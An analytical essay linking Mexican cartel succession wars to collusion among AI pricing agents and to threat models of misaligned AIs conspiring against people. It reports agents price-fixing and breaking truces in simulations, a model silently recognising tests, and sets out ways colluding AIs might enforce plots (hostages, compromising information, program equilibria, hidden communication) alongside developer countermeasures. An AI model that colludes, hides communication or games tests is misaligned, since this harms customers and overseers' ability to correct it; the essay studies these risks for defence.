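In January 2008 soldiers arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa. His brothers concluded that Guzmán had betrayed him. They had no good way to check, since the army would not reveal its sources and Guzmán would deny it either way. They faced the same problem as a price-fixing firm that has lost customers and must decide whether a partner cheated or it was unlucky. That May gunmen killed Guzmán's son Édgar, in an attack usually blamed on the brothers, and the two sides fought across several states.

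The Gulf cartel, in the northeast, had a different weakness, its armed wing. In the late 1990s the cartel's leader, Osiel Cárdenas, hired deserters from the army's special forces as bodyguards and killers. They became known as the Zetas. They owed their positions to Cárdenas, who kept directing the business from prison after his arrest in 2003. Mexico extradited him to the United States in 2007. By then the Zetas had their own income and more firepower than the men they were supposed to protect, and Cárdenas's successors had never commanded them. Early in 2010 Gulf gunmen killed a Zeta in the border city of Reynosa. The Zetas demanded the killer, the Gulf leaders refused to hand him over, and the two groups went to war.

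### Why partners attack first

Cárdenas had made the promises to the Zetas himself, and he was the one they feared. His heirs could repeat the promises, but nobody had seen them keep any. An heir may also be unable to stop his own gunmen from starting a fight, or may want a fight to prove himself.

Suppose two factions share equally in a trade worth $100 million a year. A war would shrink the trade to $70 million and give it all to the winner, and whoever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $42 million a year on average and being attacked is worth $28 million. Peace is worth $50 million to each, so neither attacks if it trusts the other. But if a faction thinks there is a chance p that the other is about to attack, waiting is worth

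50(1 − p) + 28p = 50 − 22p,

which is less than 42 once p exceeds about 36%. A boss whom both factions fear keeps p close to zero. When he disappears, each side has to guess, and each knows that the other is guessing too.

An arrest can start a war even without this fear. Suppose it weakens one faction so badly that the other would win 75% of the time by attacking first. The stronger faction can now expect $52.5 million a year from attacking, more than it gets from peace. The weaker faction could offer its rival $55 million and keep $45 million, far more than the $17.5 million it can expect if attacked. Both would prefer this split to a war if it were permanent. But the weaker faction will want an equal share again once it has recovered, perhaps within a year. Its rival would then average only $50.5 million a year over ten years of peace, so the rival attacks while it has the advantage.

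This is a commitment problem. In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) borrow the idea from political scientists who study wars between states. They add that a boss disciplines local cells, which may turn to kidnapping and extortion when he is gone.

In a study of drug wars, Juan Camilo Castillo and Dorothy Kronick modelled how bosses behave when they expect to be arrested or killed next. According to the summary in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox* (García-Ponce, 2026), these bosses become more shortsighted and more likely to break peaceful agreements, while the drug trade continues largely undisturbed.

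### Do killings rise when a leader falls?

Calderón and colleagues studied December 2006 to the end of 2010, when the government captured or killed 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants. Death certificates don't record whether a killing involved drugs, so the researchers counted killings of males aged 15 to 39, which most closely followed the government's figures for drug-related murders. They compared each municipality where a leader was captured or killed with its own past and with a weighted average of other municipalities where killings had previously followed the same path.

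In the six months after a leader's removal, killings of young men rose by 31% in the first comparison and 37% in the second, and killings of everyone else rose by 34% in both. The increase was no longer statistically clear after six months. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened.

The first comparison rests on only 13 municipalities, and the usual margin of error for the 31% runs from about 4% to 66%. The local effect also explains very little of Mexico's violence. The municipalities in the study that lost a leader or lieutenant averaged about 4.5 killings of young men a month, so a 31% rise for six months means about eight extra deaths per leader, or 150 for all 18. Almost 36,000 young men were killed in the period, even excluding Ciudad Juárez, the most violent city. The places where leaders fell may have been more violent than average, but not by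 enough to change this conclusion.

Removing leaders may still have mattered a lot, because the method understates the effect of a war like the one between Guzmán and the Beltrán Leyvas. Such a war raises killings in many places at once, including some of the municipalities used for comparison. *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, a 2015 working paper by Lindo and Padilla-Romo, examined this wider damage. It found that a leader's capture raised a municipality's homicide rate by 80% for at least a year, and that homicides also rose elsewhere in the same organization's territory. Domestic violence did not change, so a general breakdown of order seems an unlikely explanation.

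Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, disagrees about the short term. He found that violence first fell after leaders were arrested, though not after they were killed, and rose later as groups broke up and new ones took over the business. García-Ponce suggests that an arrested leader may keep some authority from prison. This fits Cárdenas, whose alliance with the Zetas outlasted his arrest by almost seven years, but not Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, whose arrest led to war within months.

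To avoid the problem that police choose where to act, the economist Melissa Dell studied close mayoral elections. Mayors from the president's party, the PAN, were more likely to cooperate with his crackdown, and whether a PAN candidate narrowly won or lost was close to chance. The probability of at least one drug-related killing in a given month was 8.4 percentage points higher after a PAN mayor took office than after another party's candidate won. The difference is large, since municipalities in her study had such a killing in only 6% of months. But Gabriela Calderón and colleagues object that Dell had no direct measure of what the government did. Dell's result concerns crackdowns in general and can't isolate the effect of losing a leader.

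### Drugs, guns and police

Other researchers blame conditions that would have made Mexico violent no matter who led the cartels. Alejandro Poiré and María Teresa Martínez argued that the government intervened where traffickers were already fighting. The comparison municipalities partly address this objection, since killings there had followed a similar path before the captures. But troops often arrived along with a capture, and the method can't separate the effect of the troops from the effect of losing the leader. A feud can also cause a capture, if one faction tells the police where to find the other's boss.

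American demand makes the routes worth fighting over, and drug prices can change their value even when no leader is captured or killed. Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo found that cocaine seizures in Colombia increased violence in Mexico by making the remaining cocaine more valuable. They estimated that the shortage could account for 10% to 14% of the rise in violence between 2006 and 2009.

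American guns also contributed to the violence. The US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, but California kept its own. Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce found that killings then rose more in Mexican municipalities near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in those near California. The increase was largest where local elections had become competitive, which suggests that guns added most to the violence where officials could no longer keep the peace.

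These findings are compatible with the studies of captures. Steady demand for drugs can't explain why killings jump in the six months after a leader is captured, though it determines how much his successors have to fight over. To isolate the effect of a capture, the studies control for lasting differences between municipalities, such as bad policing or a position near the border, so they can't measure how much those conditions contribute. I think removing leaders helps explain when and where wars began, while the market, the guns and the lack of effective police help explain why they were so deadly and lasted so long.

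The number of groups has grown as the old alliances broke up. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, counted 76 armed criminal groups in 2010 and about 200 a decade later. Such counts rely heavily on news reports and crime websites, and they depend on whether a local cell is treated as a separate group. More groups make peace harder to arrange. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy, cites a count of 11 organizations competing for the small state of Morelos, which makes 55 pairs that could come into conflict. Violence among armed groups and against civilians there rose by almost 78% in the first eight months of 2026, after the authorities had arrested several local leaders.

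### The kidnapping of Ismael Zambada

The Sinaloa cartel survived Guzmán's extradition to the United States in 2017 partly because Zambada, his old partner, was still free. Guzmán's sons, known as the Chapitos, ran one faction and Zambada led another. ACLED's *How the Sinaloa Cartel rift is redrawing Mexico's criminal map* (2025) notes that earlier losses of leaders had raised tensions between the factions.

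On 25 July 2024 one of the sons, Joaquín Guzmán López, flew to the United States with Zambada, and American agents arrested both. Early reports collected by Small Wars Journal said Guzmán López had tricked Zambada into boarding the plane to look at airfields. Zambada said he had gone to a meeting to help settle a dispute between local politicians, and Guzmán López's men had seized him there. Guzmán López admitted the kidnapping when he pleaded guilty in December 2025. He apparently hoped that delivering Zambada would help him with American prosecutors, but they said he would get no credit for it.

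Zambada's faction, the Mayiza, knew who had betrayed it, whereas the Beltrán Leyvas had had to guess. Open war began on 9 September 2024. By May 2026 the authorities had recorded 3,244 homicides and 3,836 disappearances tied to the conflict, according to Latin Times' *La Mayiza Gains Ground Against Los Chapitos Following Rocha Moya Indictment* (2026). This case also shows why studies of captures are hard to interpret, because the arrest set off the war but was itself the result of a split inside the cartel.

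The war has split the Sinaloa Cartel into smaller groups without stopping its trade. Tapia Sandoval counted four factions and more than 20 cells in July 2026 (*Guerra por el Cártel de Sinaloa*, 2026). That month the Crisis Group reported that the fighting had not slowed fentanyl shipments to the United States, according to Vanguardia's *Guerra interna del Cártel de Sinaloa no frena envío de fentanilo* (2026). CTC Sentinel found that violence in Sinaloa was 29% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, but had doubled in coastal Mazatlán.

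Both factions have turned to former enemies for help. Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, known as Chapo Isidro, inherited what remained of the Beltrán Leyva organization, which had fought both Zambada and Guzmán. *El Chapo Isidro y Los Mayos* (Flores, 2026) describes how Meza Flores backed Zambada's faction and used the war to expand in northern Sinaloa. The Chapitos reportedly allied with the Jalisco cartel, long the Sinaloa cartel's main rival. *Infighting in the Sinaloa Cartel* dates both alliances to May 2025. The partners in each alliance have reason to cooperate while they share an enemy, but little reason to expect loyalty from each other after the war.

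Mexican forces captured Meza Flores on 20 November 2026, which may soon test the Mayiza's alliance. Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11* (2026) describes the fighting that followed. Dittmar (2026), in *Chapo Isidro's Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War*, thinks the arrest could shift the balance of power but sees no sign that the war is ending.

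### Why the Jalisco cartel has held together so far

InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) traces the Jalisco cartel to the breakup of the Milenio cartel, which followed a series of killings, arrests and internal quarrels. On 22 February 2026, Mexican forces killed the Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho. Within hours, his men were burning vehicles and blocking roads in 20 states.

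By late August the cartel had not visibly split, although many analysts had expected it to. Small Wars Journal (2026) had warned that loyalties built around one man often break down when he disappears, and that regional bosses who had deferred to him might reassert themselves. CTC Sentinel found no sign of a factional war, and violence in the state of Jalisco was 41% lower than a year earlier. CTC Sentinel attributes the drop to a tactical retreat by the cartel, which had few local competitors, and notes that it was still fighting rivals in other states.

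El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, seems to have taken over. RUSI's *The Limits of Decapitation* notes that his father founded the Milenio cartel, which gives him a claim that the regional bosses can recognize without fighting over it first. *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"* (Sánchez, 2026) reported in August that he held absolute power. *US Names El Mencho's Successor* (Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann, 2026) was more doubtful in July, when the United States named him as leader. According to Cuarto Poder's *Después de Nemesio, cómo quedó estructura de grupo criminal*, the American authorities ranked two men directly below him, one of whom, Audias Flores Silva, is already under arrest.

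The cartel's structure may also have helped. García-Ponce cites the security analyst Eduardo Guerrero, who describes the cartel as a network of largely independent regional franchises. Bosses who already run their own territories have less to gain from fighting over the top job. But El Mencho's personal authority also held the franchises together, and his stepson may not be able to replace it.

Nine months of unity is weak evidence that he has, because splits can take years to turn into wars. The Sinaloa factions went to war 46 days after Zambada's arrest, but Félix Gallardo's former associates took about three years to start fighting, and the Gulf cartel and the Zetas took almost seven. The alliance with the Chapitos could fail sooner. Vision of Humanity's *Cartel fragmentation and Mexico's prospects for peace* reports that El Mencho personally supervised the deal, and warns that its collapse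 could bring back the turf wars of the late 2010s.

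## When AI agents collude, does anything enforce it?

Firms are beginning to let AI agents set prices and trade for them, and several studies have found such agents colluding at customers' expense. Researchers can easily test how these agents respond when one of them cheats, whereas they can't make a drug cartel break a truce to see how its partners respond. They can copy an entire simulated market, force one agent to cheat in the copy, and watch what the others do.

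Researchers use "collusion" to mean either an outcome or a strategy. A collusive outcome is a price well above the competitive level. A collusive strategy is a plan to punish whoever cuts the price, to make cutting unprofitable. High prices don't prove that anyone would punish a cut, since an agent may misjudge its customers or always charge double its costs. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, count sellers as colluding when they coordinate, openly or tacitly, and charge more than the competitive price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also require that cheating leave a member worse off. Customers pay the same high price whether or not punishment backs it, and firms that agree on prices break the law even if they later cheat. But researchers need the stricter definition to tell whether high prices would survive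 an attempt to undercut them.

### From simple learners to language models

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists published simulations of competing firms that used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, records in a table how well each one has done in each situation, and increasingly picks the best. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the economists forced one program to undercut another, the other cut its price too. They concluded that the threat of a price war was holding prices up, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains.

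Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found high prices when large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played almost the same game. Their evidence of punishment was less direct. The agents wrote about price wars, and each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. But a firm that cares only about today's profit will also respond to a rival's price cut, in this game by lowering its own price roughly 30% to 45% as much. When Tran and Yu told one model to maximize only the current round's profit, its prices tracked its rival's about twice as closely as GPT-4's had in the earlier study, although that instruction gave it no reason to punish anyone.

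### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu pause a running market and duplicate it, including each agent's history, its notes and the random numbers that will affect its later choices. In one copy, they make an agent cheat by cutting its price by 10% for a single round. Both copies continue, and apart from some noise, any difference in the rival's later prices comes from the cut. For example, if both firms were charging $1.81, the cheat drops to $1.63, and a rival that charges $1.63 in the next round but $1.81 in the undisturbed copy has matched the cut in full. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if the rival lowers its price by more than a firm maximizing its immediate profit would, and the cheat doesn't gain from the cut.

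They first checked that the test detects punishment by running it on Q-learning programs, which are known to punish. When a rival cut its price, the programs cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the rival lost money. But the programs also cut their prices by about as much after a rival *raised* its price, so they seem to react to any change from the usual price rather than to cheating in particular.

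The same kind of program behaved differently in a simulated financial market. Two traders who know what an asset is worth can earn the most together by trading cautiously, because large orders move the price against them. The Q-learning traders held back almost as much as full collusion would require. Yet when one traded more aggressively, the other never reacted, and the aggressive trader profited. Their caution looked like collusion but was a learning error, because the programs had stopped placing large orders after some unlucky results.

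### Two pairs with the same profits

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. In their pricing game, each unit costs $1.00 to make, the competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.93. They trained Qwen3-0.6B against different rivals, then had it compete with a copy of itself. The table shows the results of the first training run of each kind. The last column gives the cheater's gain as a multiple of one round's competitive profit.

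| Rival in training | Price the copies charge | Profit (competitive = 1) | Share of a 10% cut that the other copy follows | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0% | −0.08 |
| A rival that repeats the model's last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| A rival that often cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The model that trained against itself learned to set its price 50 cents above its cost, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied every dollar amount by ten, it still added only 50 cents, although the competitive markup was now $4.73.

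The model was trained against a rival that copied the model's last price. It learned not to cut its price, because the rival would match any cut in the next round. But the rival never cut first, so the model never learned how to respond to a cut. Two copies of the model keep prices high when they play each other, even though either could undercut the other without retaliation. All three training runs of this kind ended the same way.

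The cheating rival normally charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds. Matching the cut was profitable right away, so the model learned to match. Two copies of this model also charge $2.00, and their prices and profits don't distinguish them from the unprotected pair.

The difference appears when one firm cuts its price. Suppose there are 100 potential customers. Under the game's demand formula, two firms charging $2.00 sell to 33 customers each and make $33 each in profit. If one cuts its price to $1.80, it sells to 53 customers and makes $42. A rival that never punishes stays at $2.00, so the cheat keeps the extra $9 and can do it again. A rival that matches the cut charges $1.80 in the next round. If the cheat has gone back to $2.00 by then, it sells to only 24 customers and makes $24, which wipes out the gain. If both charge $1.80 after that, each makes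 slightly less than the original $33, so the cheat ends up worse off.

The remedy depends on whether the programs punish price cuts. If neither would, prices stay high only because neither program tries a cut. Retraining a program, changing its instructions or letting one discounter into the market may be enough to bring prices down. If the programs match cuts, a firm that tries a discount loses money and has reason to raise its price again. An authority would then have to weaken the matching response, for example by delaying it, since slow detection also makes cheating more profitable when people fix prices.

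Even the matching was weak enforcement. Only four of the nine runs against the cheating rival produced copies that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable, and in two of those the cut was only narrowly unprofitable. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Cuts of 5% or less were profitable even when the rival matched them, because $2.00 is above the monopoly price, so a small joint reduction raises both firms' profits.

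The model would have earned about 5% more by starting a deliberate price war than by matching. If it had answered a cheat with a very low price, the rival would have stopped cheating for ten rounds. No language model learned this unaided, because in each run the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 training answers. When Tran and Yu forced the low price into one answer in ten, the model learned to use it in all four runs, but in three of them only in situations similar to the forced ones. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience. Untrained language models more than 50 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B tried the low price no more often.

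### One prompted model out of nine

A firm may prefer to instruct a ready-made model rather than train its own. Tran and Yu tested nine models this way in the pricing game, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in immediate profit would have matched 37% of it. One of its written plans included the instruction "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". But it settled near the monopoly price in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

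Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of those two sessions and changed the goal so that only the current round's profit counted. The model now followed just 40% of each price cut, although its notes still contained the plan to match. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which punishing a cheat is worthwhile only for someone who cares about the future. However, the comparison covered only four cuts. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of what it would do.

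Patience matters in other experiments as well. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that language-model agents charge high prices when instructed to value future profits, and competitive prices otherwise. The price increase shrank from 36% with three patient agents to 11% with four and 3% with five, much as Stigler's theory would suggest. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented sustained collusion. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), high prices are easier to maintain when a firm shows its agent the rival's past prices and asks it for a single price. These results are consistent with agents enforcing high prices, but they don't show what agents would do to a cheat.

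Tran and Yu studied two simple markets, and the models they trained were small. Their test lasts one round, so it would miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may punish cheating more reliably.

### High prices without a threat

Some agents keep prices high even where none of them could punish a cut. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compared simple learning programs that kept the same competitor with ones that switched between several. Keeping the same competitor raised profits, averaged over training, by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Prices rose about as much in the half of the conditions where the part of the program that set the price could not see what its rival charged, and so could not respond to a cut.

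One possible explanation is that when one program tries a high price, both may earn more in that round, and each then raises its estimate of how profitable its own price is. Prices drift up together without either program reacting to the other. This explanation remains tentative because only about half of the predictions Arslan and colleagues derived from it held up. In the conditions where programs could see each other's prices, ordinary profit-seeking accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment, and the test for the rest was inconclusive. Hiding prices from competitors would therefore remove the threat of retaliation but might not lower prices.

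### Agents that can talk

People cooperate much more when they can talk first, but the agents in Tran and Yu's pricing game could not send messages. In the trading market, Tran and Yu let two small models exchange short messages. One of them, Qwen3-8B, proposed acting together in about 80% of the messages where there was something to gain from trading. It never threatened to punish cheating, and it did not respond when the other trader cheated. But these traders earned no more than competitive profits, so they had no successful collusion to defend.

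Agrawal and colleagues ran auctions in which five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal. Sellers who could message one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average sale price was $90.52 with messaging and $87.71 without it, compared with a competitive price of $90. But the margins of error overlap, and messaging did not raise the sellers' total profit. The researchers did not measure punishment. There may also have been little need for enforcement, because undercutting the others could bring a seller little extra business when each could sell only one lot per round and there were as many buyers as sellers.

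Newer models have had more to gain from cheating. In July 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, reported a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, as Reece (2026) recounts in a blog post. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, so a 2% increase in sales would more than make up the difference.

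TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could be illegal but later proposed similar schemes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations, in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

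These figures count agreements and betrayals, but not what happened to the agents that cheated. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes agents that agreed on price floors over a chat channel and "enforced" them, but agents can keep to a price floor without being ready to punish those that break it. The clearest measurement of punishment among agents that can talk is Tran and Yu's small test, which found no punishment. Researchers have also studied whether agents could hide their communication, which would make an agreement harder to discover.

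Collusion may not need much enforcement if agents keep doing what they did before. In the *Sticky Collusion* (2026) experiments, agents that had started colluding for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent kept colluding. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial memory was often enough to sustain it.

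## Where does the comparison between criminals and AI systems fail?

Pricing agents that collude cost customers money. Some researchers worry about something worse, that misaligned AIs might conspire to take power from people. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The history of crime seems to offer some comfort, through an argument that runs roughly like this:

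1. Criminals have no courts to enforce their agreements, so they cooperate poorly.
2. Misaligned AIs plotting against people would have no courts either.
3. Their plots would therefore be fragile.

The first premise is only partly true. Illegal firms tend to be small and short-lived, but many price-fixing cartels have lasted for years, and the Sicilian Mafia has lasted for more than a century. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that AIs would have no better substitute for a court than criminals do.

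A plot may not have to last long, either. An agreement with a 1% chance of breaking down each day has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year but a 93% chance of lasting a week, which might be enough time to seize power. But partners who need each other for only a week have little future business to lose if they cheat, so something else has to stop them from cheating.

### Which of the criminals' methods would work for AIs?

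| Method | Among criminals | Between AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | Mafia families kill informers | Weaker, because destroying one running copy matters little if others remain |
| Hostages | Cocaine traffickers exchanged relatives | Doubtful, because an AI that hands over a copy of itself still has the original |
| Kin | 'Ndrangheta clans recruit their own sons | Uncertain, because copies of a model are very similar but may not care about one another |
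| Reputation | A known name is worth protecting | Weaker, because developers can alter or reset a model |
| Compromising information | Partners can send each other to prison | Could work, because developers may retrain or shut down an AI that another exposes |
| A common judge | A commission hears disputes | Possible but expensive |
| A long future | Future business outweighs the gain from cheating | Depends on whether the AI expects its developer to replace it |

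An AI's reputation for honesty in small matters is also weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes are much higher, according to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs. The winner of a contest no longer needs a good reputation if it can eliminate its rivals, and a darknet seller who plans to retire is in a similar position.

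The same article considers a shared judge, a more capable system that several AIs might jointly build to assess whether each of them means to keep its promises. The judge would need far more computing power than the AIs it assessed, and might use more resources than their agreements were worth. The AIs would also have to stop any one of them from taking control of the judge, as Riina took control of the Palermo commission.

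An AI's future depends largely on its developer. With the payoffs used earlier, a deal needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose an AI cares about the next round as much as this one, but there is a 60% chance that its developer will replace it first. Its discount factor is then 0.4, and the deal fails. If there is an even chance that any replacement will share its aims and honour the deal, the discount factor rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the deal can hold. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests changing the training data between generations to make shared aims less likely.

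### Promises written in code

AIs might be able to make promises that no criminal can. In a program equilibrium, an idea that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, each party hands its decision to a program that can read the other party's program. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would normally cheat, and suppose each submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, cheat.*

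If both sides submit a program that keeps the deal only when the other program is identical, each side gets 3. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program cheats, and the side that switched gets at most 1. Neither side gains by changing its program, so the agreement holds without a court or a second round.

This version is brittle, because one extra space would make the programs differ. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that usually simulates how the other program would act against it, then copies that action. Occasionally it cooperates without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

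A program equilibrium also requires proof that the code shown is the code that runs. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cryptographic prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so a response that costs one cent to produce might cost most of a dollar to prove. The proof identifies the model but doesn't show whether the model intends to keep a promise.

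An AI model consists of billions of numbers rather than readable rules, and even developers with full access to their own models struggle to understand them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions.

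Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Some of the company's monitors are now based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

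A far more capable AI might interpret other models better than people can. AIs might also redesign themselves to be easier to interpret, if being trusted were valuable enough. A reader of the article on commitment suggested that two AIs could instead run copies of each other in invented situations where the copies could betray a partner. But a copy might behave well only because it recognized the test.

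### Copies, delegates and merged aims

Two copies of one model might cooperate without inspecting each other. If they face the same choice and reason in the same way, each can expect the other to choose as it does. Let s be the chance that they choose alike, and suppose the victim of a cheat gets nothing. A copy that keeps the deal can expect 3s, and one that cheats can expect s + 5(1 − s). Keeping the deal is better when

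3s > 5 − 4s, or s > 5/7.

So the copies should cooperate if each is more than about 71% sure that the other will choose as it does. Many philosophers reject this reasoning, arguing that each copy would still gain by cheating because its choice doesn't cause the other's. The copies also need to be in similar situations, because different instructions or memories could lead them to choose differently. In the pricing experiments, copies of a model sometimes cooperated and sometimes didn't.

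An AI could also appoint a delegate, a simpler program bound to instructions that the other side can inspect. Darknet markets already do something like this when they require two of three digital keys to release a payment. A simple delegate is easy to check but can handle only simple bargains. One that could negotiate over a complicated plot might be as hard to check as the AI that appointed it. The other side would also still need to know that the AI could not overrule its delegate.

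Two AIs might go further and hand everything they control to a successor that pursues both their aims, an idea that Wei Dai has discussed. If U and V measure how well an outcome serves each AI, the successor could maximize

wU + (1 − w)V,

where w is the weight on the first AI's aims. Small differences in the weight can matter a great deal. Suppose each AI wants resources for its own projects and values each extra unit as much as the last. With w = 0.51, the successor gives everything to the first AI. If each instead values resources by their square root, so that extra units matter less and less, equal weights divide them equally and w = 0.6 gives the first AI about 69%.

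Two AIs that agreed to build a shared successor would have to settle how much weight to give each one's aims, state those aims precisely and check that the successor had them. People don't know how to do this for current models. If they did, they could build AIs whose aims they had checked, and would have less reason to fear that AIs would plot together.

### When commitments cause conflict

Making promises easier to believe doesn't always help the parties cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify the other's commitment. The demands total 120%, and neither successor can back down. Each AI could have promised to lower its demand if the two proved incompatible, but the other might then have demanded more.

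The group therefore studies commitments that make conflict less destructive without changing what each side demands. For example, two AIs might agree that if their demands clash and they fight, neither will use a weapon that would ruin both. Each would still have reason to make the same demands, but a failed negotiation would do less damage.

People would not necessarily benefit if a plot among AIs collapsed. Mexican civilians did not become safer when drug cartels split, and a war between powerful AIs could harm everyone caught in it.

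### What developers can do that police cannot

Developers can make a thousand copies of an AI and offer each one a chance to join a conspiracy, which police can't do with a mafioso. If a model would join in 1% of cases, they have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once in 300 independent tests. They can also change one detail at a time to find out what led it to join.

Developers can retrain an AI model, which creates a commitment problem for its partners. A promise it makes today may no longer hold after its developer changes its aims or removes its memory. Developers can also reward a model for reporting other AIs, whereas police must work with the loyalties an informer already has.

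Tests are less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected. Retraining can also fail in ways that developers don't notice. Only people who still control the computers can test and retrain a model, so these powers matter most before a plot succeeds.

### Leniency for machines

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests how measures people use against collusion could apply to AI agents. The table gives the main examples and some of the problems the paper identifies.

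| Measure against people | Version for AI agents | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, prison and bans | Penalties in training, fewer tools, exclusion from a platform | A developer can alter a banned model slightly and enter it as a new one |
| Leniency and whistleblower rewards | Immunity for the first agent to report, or agents that specialize in reporting others | Agents may file false reports, or take turns colluding and reporting |
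| Monitoring and audits | Records of messages and actions, overseer agents, random audits | Agents with similar training may act alike without colluding, and colluding agents may adapt |
| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed information, changing partners, varied models | The same restrictions can prevent useful cooperation |
| Governance | Outside audits, gradual release, human power to shut agents down | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

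Some of these measures have worked in simulations. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which simple pricing programs reliably learned to collude until researchers penalized them for charging more than the market average. Collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large. A real regulator would find this harder, because it may not know the competitive price.

Another proposal protects whichever agent cuts its price first. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 per round if the others retaliate. If the platform guarantees the cheater 3 per round during any retaliation, it can't lose by cheating. Every agent then has reason to cheat first, so the agreement should collapse before the platform has to pay anything. This assumes the agents work out that cheating is safe. Some pricing agents have kept prices high even though nobody would have punished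 a cut, so the guarantee might not change what they do.

Leniency also depends on conspirators knowing that they are conspiring. Tommaso Buscetta could explain how the Mafia's commission worked because he had known its members for years. An agent that learned to collude by trial and error may not know it is colluding, and so may have nothing to confess. Investigators may also be unable to tell which agent, or which part of its training, was responsible. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem.

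The measures can also interfere with one another. Restricting messages makes it harder for agents to plot but may stop an agent from reporting the others. Changing agents' identities prevents stable partnerships but makes repeat offenders harder to punish, unless the platform keeps its own record of who they are.

### Can people keep superintelligent systems from colluding?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human abilities. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes dividing work among many specialized systems instead of giving it all to one powerful agent. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for flaws, and people would choose among the plans. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, lists conditions that make collusion harder, including many participants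 with different histories and conflicting goals, few channels of communication, and single decisions rather than repeated ones. It also helps if one honest participant can expose the rest.

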